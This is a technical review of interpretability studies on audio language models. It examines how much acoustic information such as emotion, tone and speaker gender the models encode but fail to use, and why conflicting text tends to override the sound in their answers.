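A probe may be able to read information that the model doesn't use in its answer. Suppose the final state has two numbers, and the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" equals the first number. Frightened voices produce the state (0.5, 3) and calm voices produce (0.5, −3). A probe can tell the voices apart perfectly using the second number, but the logit difference is 0.5 for both, so the model always answers "yes". In a middle layer, the second number might still matter, because later layers could use it to change the first.

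### One clip as sound and as a caption

Fan and colleagues used the logit lens to read Qwen3-Omni's states at the audio positions. For each answer option, they took the best rank that its first token reached at any audio position in layers 17 to 38 of 48. Choosing the option with the best rank gave a balanced accuracy of 40.0% with the real recording, 32.2% with another clip of the same category and 21.8% with silence. The other clip is a fairer comparison than silence, which produced fewer audio positions and so fewer chances of a good rank. The lens can therefore detect something specific to the recording, though the advantage over the other clip is only 7.8 percentage points.

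The model also received the same clip in two forms, as a recording and as a caption it had written without mentioning emotion. With a recording of a roar, the word "lion" was readable at many audio positions, and the model answered "Lion". When the model received only its caption, it answered "Wolf", and "lion" was almost unreadable outside the printed options.

On 27 clips where the audio and caption runs disagreed, the speaker's correct role, such as priest, was readable in 88.9% of the audio runs and 70.4% of the caption runs, a difference of only five clips. The behavioural evidence is stronger. On 1,000 MMAU questions, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy was 7.6 percentage points higher when it answered from the audio than when it answered from the caption, and 11.1 points higher on environmental sounds. It evidently used some information that its captions had left out.

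A patching experiment by Fan and colleagues supports this. They took ten clips that the model got right with the audio and wrong with the audio zeroed, then restored the real states at the audio positions in the zeroed runs. This recovered the right answer for all ten clips in the early layers, nine in the middle layers and none in roughly the last fifth of the layers. By then, the answer no longer depended on the audio positions. But the patch restored everything at those positions, so it doesn't show that the particular concept the lens found was responsible.

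The model sometimes answered spoken trivia questions incorrectly even though the right answer was readable in its middle layers. For 87 questions that it answered correctly when written but incorrectly when spoken, the right answer was readable there in 62% of the spoken runs and 83% of the written ones.

### Removing only the conflicting text

Gao and colleagues deleted only the text that contradicts the recording to test whether a model that follows false text could have answered correctly from the sound.

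Let $y_a$ be the answer that the sound supports and $y_t$ the answer that the text supports. Let $s_A(y)$ be the log-probability of answer $y$, among the allowed answers, in the run without the conflicting text, and $s_J(y)$ the same quantity in the joint run, which includes it. The two margins are

$$M_A = s_A(y_a) - s_A(y_t), \qquad M_J = s_J(y_a) - s_J(y_t).$$

In one item, an alarm sounds continuously for 23 seconds and the question is whether the sound is constant. The joint prompt adds the sentence "The sound is not constant". Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.8 without this sentence and 0.1 with it. The log odds of "yes" are then $M_A = \ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.4$ without the sentence and $M_J = \ln(0.1/0.9) = -2.2$ with it, so the more likely answer changes from the one that matches the sound to the one that matches the text. Gao and colleagues count a conflict as a reversal if $M_A >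 0$ and $M_J < 0$.

The tests covered Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Voxtral-Small on four tasks, with 200 items per task. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Task | Accuracy, matching text (%) | Accuracy, conflicting text (%) | Accuracy, conflicting text removed (%) | Reversals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sounds | 99.4 | 18.2 | 85.0 | 69.3 |
| Vocal sounds | 96.7 | 14.4 | 75.9 | 73.1 |
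| Emotion | 98.4 | 5.0 | 48.9 | 56.6 |
| Spoken words (ALME) | 97.1 | 34.4 | 96.5 | 57.5 |
| Average | 97.9 | 18.0 | 76.6 | 64.1 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the models often had the right information from the audio but followed the conflicting text instead. The evidence is strong for spoken words, where the models were nearly always right once that text was removed, but much weaker for emotion, where they were right only 48.9% of the time.

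The reversal rate also needs a baseline. A model that couldn't recognise emotion would still prefer the right emotion to the one in the text about half the time, by chance. If it then always followed the text, about 50% of conflicts would count as reversals. Qwen2-Audio followed the text in every emotion conflict and had a reversal rate of 52.5%, so its emotion reversals are almost no evidence that it had recognised the emotion.

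The figures for spoken words are slightly inconsistent. If 96.5% of answers were right without the text and 65.6% followed the text when it was present, at least 62.1% of the items must have switched, not 57.5%. The accuracies and the margins may have been scored slightly differently. The discrepancy is too small to change the conclusion.

### What patching the answer position shows

To find out where the two runs diverge, Gao and colleagues copied residual-stream states from the run without the conflicting text into the joint run. They used only reversals in which the model's actual answer was right without the text and wrong with it. Patching the answer position restored the right answer in 81% of these cases on average, with 98% on everyday sounds and 50% on emotion. Patching the audio or instruction positions never restored it.

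Gao and colleagues treat the two zeros as negative controls and infer that neither perception nor instruction handling is the problem. But the zero at the audio positions was guaranteed. Both runs contain the same recording, and the text comes after it, so the text can't change the states at the audio positions. The patch replaced each state with an identical copy and would have had no effect even if the model had perceived the sound poorly.

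The zero at the instruction positions is more informative, because the question follows the conflicting sentence, so its states can differ between the runs. But the answer position can still attend directly to that sentence, so restoring the question's states may not be enough even if the sentence changed them.

Success at the answer position is also partly guaranteed, because patching the last layer there transfers the other run's prediction, which the selection ensured was right. The useful finding is that the patch starts to work in the middle-to-late layers, before the final output step.

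Patches from other recordings suggest that the state at the answer position carries the answer rather than the evidence for it. In Qwen2-Audio, on yes-or-no questions about everyday sounds, patching in a state from another recording, chosen at random, restored the right answer in 107 of 110 cases when that recording had the same answer, and in 0 of 90 when it had a different one. So a successful patch doesn't show that the joint run still contained information about its own recording.

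Probes give more direct evidence. For Qwen2-Audio on vocal sounds, Gao and colleagues trained separate probes on runs with and without conflicting text. In the last eight layers, the probes identified the sound's answer with an accuracy of 0.90 without the text and 0.91 with it. But when they applied the probe trained without the text to runs with it, accuracy was 0.79 in the first eight layers and only 0.09 in the last eight, below the roughly 0.17 expected from guessing among six labels. A score below chance makes sense if the directions that represent the sound's answer in runs without the text represent the text's answer in runs with it. This suggests that the model kept the information about the sound but no longer used it to choose the answer, though the evidence covers only one model and one task.

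### Correcting the answer with a second run

Gao and colleagues turned the comparison into a decoding rule called GACL (Gated Audio Counterfactual Logit Correction). It moves the logits of the joint run, $z_J$, towards those of the run without the conflicting text, $z_A$:

$$z = z_J + \alpha\,(z_A - z_J), \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{clip}(\lambda R N,\,0,\,1).$$

Here $N$ is 1 if the two runs give different answers and the run without the text gives a valid one, and 0 otherwise. The reliability $R$ is the gap in log-probability between the best and second-best answers in the run without the text, divided by a threshold $\tau$ and limited to between 0 and 1. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strong the correction is.

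In the alarm example, the gap is 1.4, so $R = 1$ with $\tau = 0.5$. If $\lambda = 0.5$, the corrected margin is $-2.2 + 0.5 \times 3.6 = -0.4$, and the model still answers "no". If $\lambda = 1$, the margin is 1.4 and the answer changes to "yes". Any $\alpha$ above 0.61 is enough to change the answer.

A correction like this can lower accuracy when the text is right. Gao and colleagues therefore limited how much accuracy a method could lose when the text matched the audio, and averaged its gain on conflicts over limits from 0 to 5 percentage points. GACL gained 33.3 points on this measure, compared with 15.5 for audio-aware decoding, an earlier method that uses a run without audio for comparison. In a separate test on two models, telling the model to prioritise the audio raised accuracy on conflicts by 6.7 points, while GACL raised it by 34.1 with the same loss on matching text. With fixed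 settings, GACL also raised the accuracy of the vision model Qwen3-VL-2B on conflicts between images and text from 43.0% to 83.5%.

GACL gained only 8.9 points on emotion, compared with an average of 52.6 on the other tasks. One would expect this if the models often can't recognise the emotion.

Most of GACL's benefit comes from running the model without the conflicting text. A simpler rule that uses the answer from this text-free run whenever the run is confident enough gained 29.5 points. GACL's success therefore shows that the models can often answer from the sound when the text is absent, but not that the acoustic information was still available when they processed both together. The method also requires knowing which text to remove, and in one test it nearly doubled the time per question, from 0.15 to 0.28 seconds.

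### Tone of voice in the state and in the answer

The same gap can appear without any conflicting text. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged looked for it in their paired recordings. In the IViE collection, speakers read sentences as questions and as statements. In CREMA-D and VESUS, actors speak in happy, sad, angry and neutral tones. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-multimodal, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio on each collection, except for DeSTA2.5-Audio on CREMA-D, which was in its training data. This left eleven combinations of model and collection.

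The researchers compared the logit lens scores of words such as "question" and "statement" at the answer position. In the best layer, these scores separated the tones with an AUROC of 0.81 to 1.00 in eight of the eleven combinations. The AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.63 in the other three, which were Phi-4 on both emotion collections and Qwen2.5-Omni on VESUS.

They then measured how much of this information reached the answers. They gave each model the transcript alone, the recording, or the transcript with the tone written out, for example "(with anger)". The recovery is

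$$\frac{\text{recall}_{\text{recording}} - \text{recall}_{\text{transcript}}}{\text{recall}_{\text{transcript with tone}} - \text{recall}_{\text{transcript}}},$$

where recall is the share of clips with a given tone that the model labels correctly. On a fourth collection, ESD, Audio Flamingo 3 had a recall of 20.7% with the transcript, 68.0% with the recording and 99.1% with the written tone, so its recovery was 60%. The table gives the recovery on the main collections.

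| Model | Question or statement, IViE (%) | Emotion, CREMA-D (%) | Emotion, VESUS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36 | 48 | 24 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31 | 23 | 16 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30 | 92 | 43 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0 | – | 59 |

Peng and Nuchged classify seven of the eleven combinations as underuse, meaning that the tone can be decoded with the lens but the answers only partly reflect it. The recovery probably exaggerates the problem, because an actor's voice may be more ambiguous than a written "(with anger)". Audio Flamingo 3 had a recall of 57% on VESUS, and a probe on its projector's output was right 69% of the time. Fully using the information available to this probe would therefore have improved the answers by only about 12 percentage points.

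DeSTA2.5 on IViE is the most extreme case. A linear classifier could separate questions from statements perfectly using the model's internal state, but the model answered "statement" for every recording. However, DeSTA2.5 also receives a transcript, and if the transcript included question marks, they alone could explain the perfect separation.

### Pushing the answer towards a tone

To test whether the readable information could affect the answer, Peng and Nuchged added a direction to the state at the answer position, in the layer where the lens worked best:

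$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d, \qquad d = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

For anger, $\mu_+$ is the average state for angry clips and $\mu_-$ the average for neutral ones. Adding $d$ made the expected answer more likely in all 18 tested combinations of a model and a two-way contrast, with slopes from 0.29 to 3.20 log-odds per unit of $\alpha$. In Qwen2.5-Omni on CREMA-D, recall for anger rose from 36.6% without $d$ to 75.9% at $\alpha = 1$ and 100% at $\alpha = 2$.

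These results add less to the lens results than they seem to. If the lens scores "angry" higher for angry clips than for neutral ones, then $d$ already points towards the word "angry", and adding $d$ in a late layer will usually raise that word's logit directly. This can happen for neutral clips too. Peng and Nuchged describe the effect as a bias towards one answer rather than a selective recovery of the right one.

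They also replaced the state with one from a matched donor recording, in which the same speaker says the same or nearly the same sentence in the opposite tone. On VESUS, this shifted the log-odds towards the donor's tone by 0.9 to 1.3 in Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.4 to 0.6 in Phi-4, and 3.3 to 5.2 in Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5. Because these states occur naturally, the tone was probably already influencing the log-odds in ordinary runs. If so, "ignored" is too strong a word, because the models used the tone, but often too weakly to change the answer.

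Finally, the researchers repeated the push using sparse features. In each combination, between 33 and 102 features, at most 0.5% of the total, accounted for 95% of the estimated effect on the log-odds. Shifting only these features raised recall to at least 99% in 17 of the 18 combinations. The exception was Phi-4 on neutral and angry clips from VESUS, where recall for anger rose from 9% to 78%.

This shows that a small set of features can control the answer, but not that the edited model recognises the tone better, because a model that answered "angry" to everything would also have a recall of 100% for anger. The autoencoder itself also affects the answers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, passing the state through it without changing any features raised recall for questions from about 14% to 46%.

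### A poor decision rule or an incomplete readout

A model's answers can fail to reflect information it represents, either because the rule for choosing an answer from the logits is poor or because the information never affects the logits. As an example of the first case, suppose angry clips produce logits of 3 for "angry" and 4 for "neutral", while neutral clips produce 1 and 4. The model always answers "neutral". But the logit for "angry" minus the logit for "neutral" is −1 for angry clips and −3 for neutral ones, so choosing "angry" whenever the difference is above −2 would always be right. The earlier example with a two-number state is the second case. No rule based on the logits could help there, because the useful number never affects them.

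Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, measured both problems. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen2-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Phi-4-multimodal to choose one of four lettered emotions for each clip in CREMA-D and VESUS. They then compared four accuracies at the same answer position:

- $A_{\text{gen}}$, from the answer the model generates
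- $A_{\text{opt}}$, from choosing the highest of the four option logits
- $A_{\text{aff}}$, from a linear classifier fitted to the differences between those logits
- $A_{\text{state}}$, from a linear classifier fitted to the whole final state

They tested both classifiers on speakers who were not in the training data. The total gap splits exactly into three parts:

$$A_{\text{state}} - A_{\text{gen}} = (A_{\text{opt}} - A_{\text{gen}}) + (A_{\text{aff}} - A_{\text{opt}}) + (A_{\text{state}} - A_{\text{aff}}).$$

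Choosing the answer with the highest logit gave practically the same accuracy as using the generated answer. Across the ten combinations of model and collection, average accuracy rose from 47.4% for generated answers to 57.1% with refitted logits, and then to 75.2% with the whole state. The first gain is called the decision-rule gap and the second the readout-coverage gap. The table gives the results for CREMA-D.

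| Model | Generated answer (%) | Refitted logits (%) | Whole state (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 90.6 | 94.3 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.3 | 90.0 | 95.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.7 | 73.3 | 87.1 |
| Kimi-Audio | 39.9 | 58.5 | 85.7 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 27.9 | 35.4 | 72.2 |

Qwen2-Audio mainly has a poor decision rule, while most of Phi-4's information about emotion never reaches the option logits.

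A correction that needs no labels can fix part of the decision rule. Peng and Nuchged averaged each option's probability over the test set, then lowered the logits of options the model favoured and raised the others. This improved the generated answers in all ten combinations, by 1.0 to 13.9 percentage points. The method assumes that the four emotions are equally common. That is nearly true of these collections but unlikely for ordinary phone calls, where the correction could make a model report anger too often.

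The whole-state figures don't measure what the models understand, because the classifier learns from labelled clips and can exploit simple cues in acted speech. In CREMA-D, loudness alone separates angry clips from sad ones with an AUROC of 0.98, and a classifier using only ten acoustic measurements reaches 64.0% on the four emotions. Such cues don't explain everything, however, since three directions outside the readout still predicted emotion with 34.7% to 75.2% accuracy after the researchers removed the effects of twenty measurements from them.

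The Phi-4 result also shows why a failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent. *Represented but Ignored* reports that a probe on Phi-4's projector output reached only 54% on CREMA-D, no better than with a random encoder, and concludes that the model loses the emotion before the text model receives it. But the classifier in the later study reached 72.2% at the answer position, and information about the voice can reach that position only through the projector. The earlier probe averaged over the whole clip, which may have hidden the information.

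### Testing information outside the readout

Peng and Nuchged tested whether the models use the emotion information that doesn't directly affect the option logits. They paired clips of the same speaker saying the same sentence with different emotions, then replaced four dimensions of one clip's state in a late layer with the other clip's values. They compared three sets of dimensions: four that directly affect the option logits, four outside that set from which a classifier could predict emotion, and four chosen at random from outside the first set.

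Replacing the readout dimensions changed the answer 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points more often than replacing random ones. For the emotion dimensions outside the readout, the difference was at most 2.1 points. Replacing these moved answers significantly towards the donor's emotion in only one of the ten combinations, Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, by 1.1 points.

Models can use information outside the readout. In Audio Flamingo 3 on CREMA-D, replacing the whole state changed 88.3% of answers, while replacing only the dimensions that feed the logits changed 11.8%. Much of what affected the answers in that layer was therefore outside the readout, but not in the four dimensions that the classifier had picked out. The model may not use the directions that are easiest for a probe to read.

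The researchers repeated the test at eight layers of Qwen2-Audio, using only CREMA-D. The effect of the emotion dimensions outside the readout was 0.1 points at layer 16, peaked at 1.4 points at layer 20 and fell to 0.6 at layer 31. The effect of the readout dimensions rose from almost nothing at layer 16 to 1.4 points at layer 20 and 49.8 at layer 31. Some of this rise is inevitable, because changing the readout dimensions close to the output changes the logits almost directly. The small peak at layer 20 suggests that information outside the readout has some influence midway through the model, but this may not hold for other models.

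*Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) reports a similar readout failure on multiple-choice questions. Probes could still read the acoustic information at layer 31, but the output matrix did not turn it into the right answer letter. Updating only the answer-letter rows of that matrix closed most of the gap. This amounts to building a trained linear probe into the model's output, so the result confirms that the information was available but not that the original model was using it.

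### Information that fades before the answer

Better readouts can't recover information the model has already lost. Li and colleagues found that acoustic cues to pain were easiest to decode in the early audio representations and weakened in later layers, while information about pain from the spoken words strengthened. Some acoustic cues survived to the final layers, but the models did not use them to infer pain. *Heard but Not Heeded* also found that four models encoded paralinguistic information strongly in the audio encoder but differed in how they used it later.

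Peng and colleagues tried to repair the loss by training small adapters in the layers where acoustic information becomes harder to read. Their measurements after training were consistent with the models making better use of information they had already encoded.

Li and colleagues wrote acoustic cues into the prompt as text. This helped most when a model compared two recordings of the same speaker and did not help with single recordings, perhaps because a description of pitch or loudness is hard to interpret without information about how the person normally speaks. Adding the audio back often lowered accuracy, which suggests that the model's representation of the voice can conflict with a written description of it.

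## Tracing how conflicting text overrides sound

When a model encodes a sound correctly but repeats a sentence that contradicts it, the text must override the sound somewhere between the input and the answer. Two studies from 2026, both relying heavily on Qwen2-Audio, tried to find out how. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues conclude that the components that process text actively suppress the sound. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the model copies the false claim into later tokens, which pass it on to the answer. They could both be right, since the text could suppress the sound and also reach the answer through later tokens.

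### Finding a circuit and testing it

A circuit is a subset of components that reproduces most of a model's behaviour on a task. Cho and colleagues searched Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox for two circuits each, one for written statements and one for the same statements in speech. They took matched pairs of English sentences from ALME, such as "Closed stations are shown in normal font" and "Open stations are shown in normal font", and synthesised speech for both. The model answers A or B to a question about which stations appear in normal font. The two sentences in each pair had the same number of tokens, which patching by position requires.

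The search had four steps:

1. Estimate the importance of every attention head and MLP neuron, using attribution patching with integrated gradients.
2. Rank the components by this estimate and keep the top few per cent.
3. Run the original statement again, but give every component outside the selection the activation it had with the opposite statement.
4. Measure how much of the preference for the right answer survives, and enlarge the selection until enough of it does.

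The measure in step 4, called faithfulness, is a recovery rate based on logit differences:

$$F = \frac{D_{\text{circuit}} - D_{\text{opposite}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{opposite}}},$$

where $D$ is the logit of the original statement's answer minus the logit of the opposite answer. If $D$ is +3 for the original statement, −3 for the opposite one and +1.8 when only the circuit processes the original, then $F = 4.8/6 = 0.8$.

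Cho and colleagues accepted the smallest circuits that scored above 0.8, which contained 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox. Circuits this large narrow down the mechanism only a little. At equal sizes, the speech circuits were generally less faithful than the text circuits, which suggests that the models spread speech processing over more components.

A faithfulness score also depends on how researchers test the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested a well-known GPT-2 circuit that chooses the right name to complete a sentence. The circuit had scored 87% in the original test. Replacing activations along individual connections, rather than in whole components, raised the median score well above 100%. Scores varied so widely between prompts that the circuit matched the model on average but not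 on many of the prompts.

This matters for Cho and colleagues because their test replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from the opposite statement, while their later experiments replaced the circuit itself with average activations, and only at some positions. A score of 0.8 shows that the circuit is nearly sufficient for the task, but not that it is necessary.

### What the two circuits share

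Cho and colleagues divided each circuit into the components that act at the statement, at the question and at the answer position. They measured the overlap between the text and speech circuits as intersection over union. Two random selections of 20% of the components would overlap by 0.11, so they rescaled the measure so that chance overlap scores 0 and identical circuits score 1.

At the statement, the overlap was about 0.01 in Qwen2-Audio but above 0.40 in Ultravox. This may be because Ultravox's developers left its text model unchanged, so speech has to reach it in a form that its existing components can handle. Across the two models, the overlap ranged from 0.54 to 0.68 at the question and from 0.66 to 0.89 at the answer position.

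Two circuits with different components can still do the same job, so Cho and colleagues tested whether parts of the text and speech circuits were interchangeable. For example, while the model processed a written statement, they kept the speech circuit's components at the question positions instead of the text circuit's. Faithfulness stayed close to its original level when they exchanged the question or answer parts, but fell almost to the level of random components when they exchanged the statement parts.

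The exchange was partly guaranteed to succeed at the question and answer positions, because the exchanged parts already shared most of their components. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence from the same test in three vision-language models. The models' circuits for images and text overlapped by only 12% on average at the question and 38% at the answer position, but the parts were still interchangeable.

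### Similar vectors can produce different answers

Cho and colleagues also compared the vectors directly. For each audio token, they found the highest cosine similarity to any token in the written statement at the same layer, then averaged these similarities. The average rose with depth in both models, and they conclude that sound and text converge on a shared semantic space in the late layers.

Similar vectors don't have to lead to similar answers. Suppose a model represents the spoken words "two" and "three" as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the written words "two" and "three" as (0, 1) and (1, 0). Every spoken word has an identical vector among the written ones, so the average similarity between each spoken word and its closest match is 1. But if a later layer uses the first number as evidence for "two", the model will get the spoken words right and the written ones wrong.

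In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of gap by giving models the same questions in writing and in speech. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which subtracts the average vector and checks whether positions that resemble each other in the written version also do so in the spoken version. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the representations of written and spoken questions were highly similar in the middle layers.

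They then used the logit lens to calculate, at each layer, the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. Of 1,000 reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-Omni solved 233 only when they were written and 107 only when they were spoken. Over the last six layers, this margin was 0.135 higher for the written version of the 233 problems and 0.230 higher for the spoken version of the 107. Some difference is inevitable because they grouped the problems by which version the model got right. The result still shows that high similarity in the middle layers does not guarantee the same answer.

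Qwen2-Audio had no clear band of high similarity in its middle layers, although it is one of the two models in which Cho and colleagues report convergence. The discrepancy may come from using different similarity measures. If all vectors in the late layers share a large common component, cosine similarity rises for every pair of tokens, even unrelated ones, whereas CKA removes that component. Comparing each recording with the transcript of a different one would show how much of the rise depends on matching content.

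### Suppression or competition

Cho and colleagues gave the models a recording and a transcript that disagreed on the key fact. They replaced activations with averages to ablate the text circuit at the transcript's positions, the speech circuit at the audio positions, or both. The table gives the share of answers that followed the recording.

| Model and type of conflict | Intact model | Text circuit removed | Speech circuit removed | Both removed |
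|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, adjective | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2-Audio, negation | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-Audio, number | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2-Audio, time | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Ultravox, adjective | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Ultravox, negation | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Ultravox, number | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Ultravox, time | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

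Competition between the text and the sound would produce the same numbers as those in the second column of results, which Cho and colleagues take as confirmation that the text circuit actively suppresses the sound. The models had to choose between the recording's answer and the transcript's, so weakening one source favours the other. By Cho and colleagues' reasoning, the third column would show that the speech circuit suppresses the text. The ablation has much the same effect as deleting the contradictory sentence, which Gao and colleagues did directly.

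A made-up example shows what would distinguish the two explanations. Each score is the logit of the recording's answer minus the logit of the transcript's answer.

| | Sound only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | +2 | −5 | −3 |
| Complete suppression | +2 | −3 | −3 |

Removing the sound distinguishes competition from complete suppression. Under competition, the score falls from −3 to −5, while under complete suppression it stays at −3 because the sound had already stopped contributing. Removing the text raises the score from −3 to +2 in both cases, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

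In seven of the experiment's eight cases, removing the speech circuit lowered the share of answers that followed the recording. In those cases, the sound therefore still influenced answers despite the conflicting text, so the text did not completely suppress it. Partial suppression remains possible. A test for it would compare how much changing the recording shifts the logits with the conflicting transcript and with a neutral one. The difference between these shifts is the interaction from the four-input design.

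Research on text models shows what more direct evidence could look like. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model repeated the false answer 96% of the time. They then calculated how much each attention head added to the logits of "Google" and "Apple". The heads that favoured "Apple", the true answer, attended to the word "Google" and worked against the text in the prompt, mainly by lowering the logit of "Google" and only a little by raising that of "Apple".

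This kind of evidence also needs a control in which the text is true. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments and added prompts that stated the true fact. The same heads then lowered the logit of the true answer, so they seem to suppress copying in general, not just false statements. The equivalent in an audio model would be to find heads that attend to the transcript and lower the logit of the recording's answer, then check what they do when the transcript and the recording agree.

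### Giving the sound a second pass

Cho and colleagues next tried to strengthen the sound with back-patching, which copies late-layer states into earlier layers of the same model. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the recording and transcript, and store the residual stream at the audio positions in a late layer.
2. Start a second run, and replace the residual stream at those positions in an early layer with the stored states.
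3. Let the remaining layers process the replaced states as usual, and record the new answer.

In symbols, for every audio position $i$,

$$h_{\text{early},\,i} \leftarrow h_{\text{late},\,i}.$$

The sound thus goes through many of the layers twice. This is meant to make its late-layer form, which resembles text more closely, available before the model combines the two sources. Cho and colleagues replaced one, three or five neighbouring layers at a time. For each language and type of conflict, they used 50 examples to choose the best combination of layers and tested it on 100 others.

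Averaged over eight languages, the share of answers that followed the recording rose by 0.16 to 0.46 in Qwen2-Audio and by 0.07 to 0.48 in Ultravox. In English, the gains were 0.10 and 0.03. With natural instead of synthetic voices, the gains averaged 0.13 and 0.02.

Cho and colleagues treat 0.5 as a balanced reference, but a model that guesses would also score 0.5. As a check, they applied back-patching when the recording and transcript agreed, and Qwen2-Audio's accuracy stayed at about 0.92. This rules out severe damage, but not modest noise. Suppose a model gives the recording's answer when a decision score is above zero, and that this score is −1 in a conflict and +5 when the sources agree. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2 would make the model follow the recording in 31% of conflicts, but would change fewer than 1% of its answers when the sources agree.

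Other models provide better evidence, because their share rose above one half, which noise alone can't cause. It rose from 0.50 to 0.58 in SALMONN, and from 0.48 to 0.64 in Qwen3-Omni on English items, so back-patching seems to increase the influence of the sound in these models. Some of the benefit may come from the extra computation rather than the text-like form of the late states. Nikankin and colleagues tested this in vision-language models by also back-patching written inputs, and found smaller gains than for images in about 79% of cases.

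Changing the order of the inputs made Qwen2-Audio follow the recording more often than back-patching did. With the transcript last, the model followed the recording about 30% of the time, which matches its rate before back-patching. Putting the recording last raised this to about 51% without back-patching. But the same change made Ultravox follow the text more often.

Putting the recording first also limits what the experiment can show about suppression, because the transcript that follows cannot change the states at the audio positions.

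### Tone of voice and a failed replication

Banerjee and colleagues asked whether the same mechanism operates when the text contradicts the speaker's voice rather than the spoken words. They built a benchmark of 3,594 items on emotion, the speaker's gender, and sarcasm. In a typical conflict, a woman speaks, but the prompt describes the speaker as an adult male and includes a warning that the description may not match the audio.

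When the text and voice conflicted, the models followed the text 78% of the time on average, or 86% without the sarcasm items. The average leaves out SALMONN because the researchers scored it differently. The sarcasm results are hard to interpret because no model identified sarcasm from the voice alone more than 21.1% of the time. The researchers did not study the mechanism for sarcasm.

Gender in Qwen2-Audio is a much clearer case of text overriding sound. A linear probe identified the speaker's gender perfectly from layer 13 of the audio encoder onwards and at the projector's output. The model answered correctly 98.7% of the time when it had only the recording. It therefore encoded the speaker's gender and could use it, yet it followed the text 94.9% of the time when the text falsely stated the gender. The probe tested only gender, so it does not show that the model preserved information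 about emotion equally well.

Banerjee and colleagues then tried to strengthen the audio. Back-patching on emotion conflicts closed at most 12% of the logit gap between the two answers. Multiplying the audio states by up to five did not reduce text dominance either. At a factor of five, accuracy on items where the claim was true fell from 1.000 to 0.100, so the model could no longer do the task.

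To check whether these failures came from their setup, they also tried back-patching on the factual conflicts for which Cho and colleagues had reported success. They rebuilt 300 English items from ALME and used the published layers for each type of conflict. The share of answers that followed the recording went from 0.207 to 0.213. Back-patching fixed 14 answers and broke 12.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the method is sensitive to its configuration. Cho and colleagues had chosen the layers using their own audio, and the replication used a different speech synthesiser. The original results support this explanation. When Cho and colleagues used one fixed pair of layers for everything, Qwen2-Audio's average gain fell from 0.16 to 0.06, and in English the share fell by 0.04.

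The replication paper compares its result with the gain of 0.16, but that figure covers eight languages. The English gain of 0.10 is a fairer comparison, and it is still well above the replication's 95% interval of −0.027 to +0.040. Since the method did not work on the task it was designed for, Banerjee and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from its failure on tone of voice. The failed replication also weakens the case for back-patching as a general fix, because a user would have to retune it for each kind of audio.

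### Blocking attention to the claim

Weakening the text was more effective than strengthening the sound. Banerjee and colleagues used attention knockout, which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced to trace how text models recall facts. It stops one position from reading another in chosen layers. If $s_{ij}$ is a head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ before the softmax, the intervention sets

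$$s_{ij} = -\infty,$$

so that the attention weight $A[i,j]$ becomes zero and the other weights grow to fill the gap.

Geva and colleagues used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". When they blocked attention from the last token to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the model's answer fell by up to 60%. Unlike activation patching, blocking attention this way tests which route the information takes.

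An attention knockout can have no effect even when the blocked text influences the answer. Suppose the prompt contains the claim "The speaker is an adult male", then a question about the speaker's gender. If the question tokens attend to the claim in an early layer, the answer position can get "male" from them without attending to the claim itself.

Banerjee and colleagues found this pattern in multiple-choice questions. They blocked attention to the claim in all layers, first from the answer position alone and then from every position after the claim.

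| Positions blocked | Follows the voice, emotion | Follows the voice, gender | Accuracy with a true claim, emotion | Accuracy with a true claim, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.067 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Answer position only | 0.000 | 0.083 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All positions after the claim | 0.533 | 0.717 | 0.367 | 0.800 |

Blocking the answer position did almost nothing, while blocking all later positions had a large effect. This supports the idea of a relay, in which the claim reaches the answer position through the question and answer options. It also fits what Chen, Huang and Lee found, that restoring sound at the words naming the options can help recover the answer, although their inputs contained no conflicts.

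The last two columns suggest that the wide block also does some harm, but much of the drop for emotion may just reflect the loss of the true claim as a hint. Qwen2-Audio could identify emotion from the voice alone only about half the time, so it could hardly keep an accuracy of 1.000 without that claim. Gender is a better test of damage because the model can identify it almost perfectly from the voice. Its accuracy on gender with a true claim still fell to 0.800.

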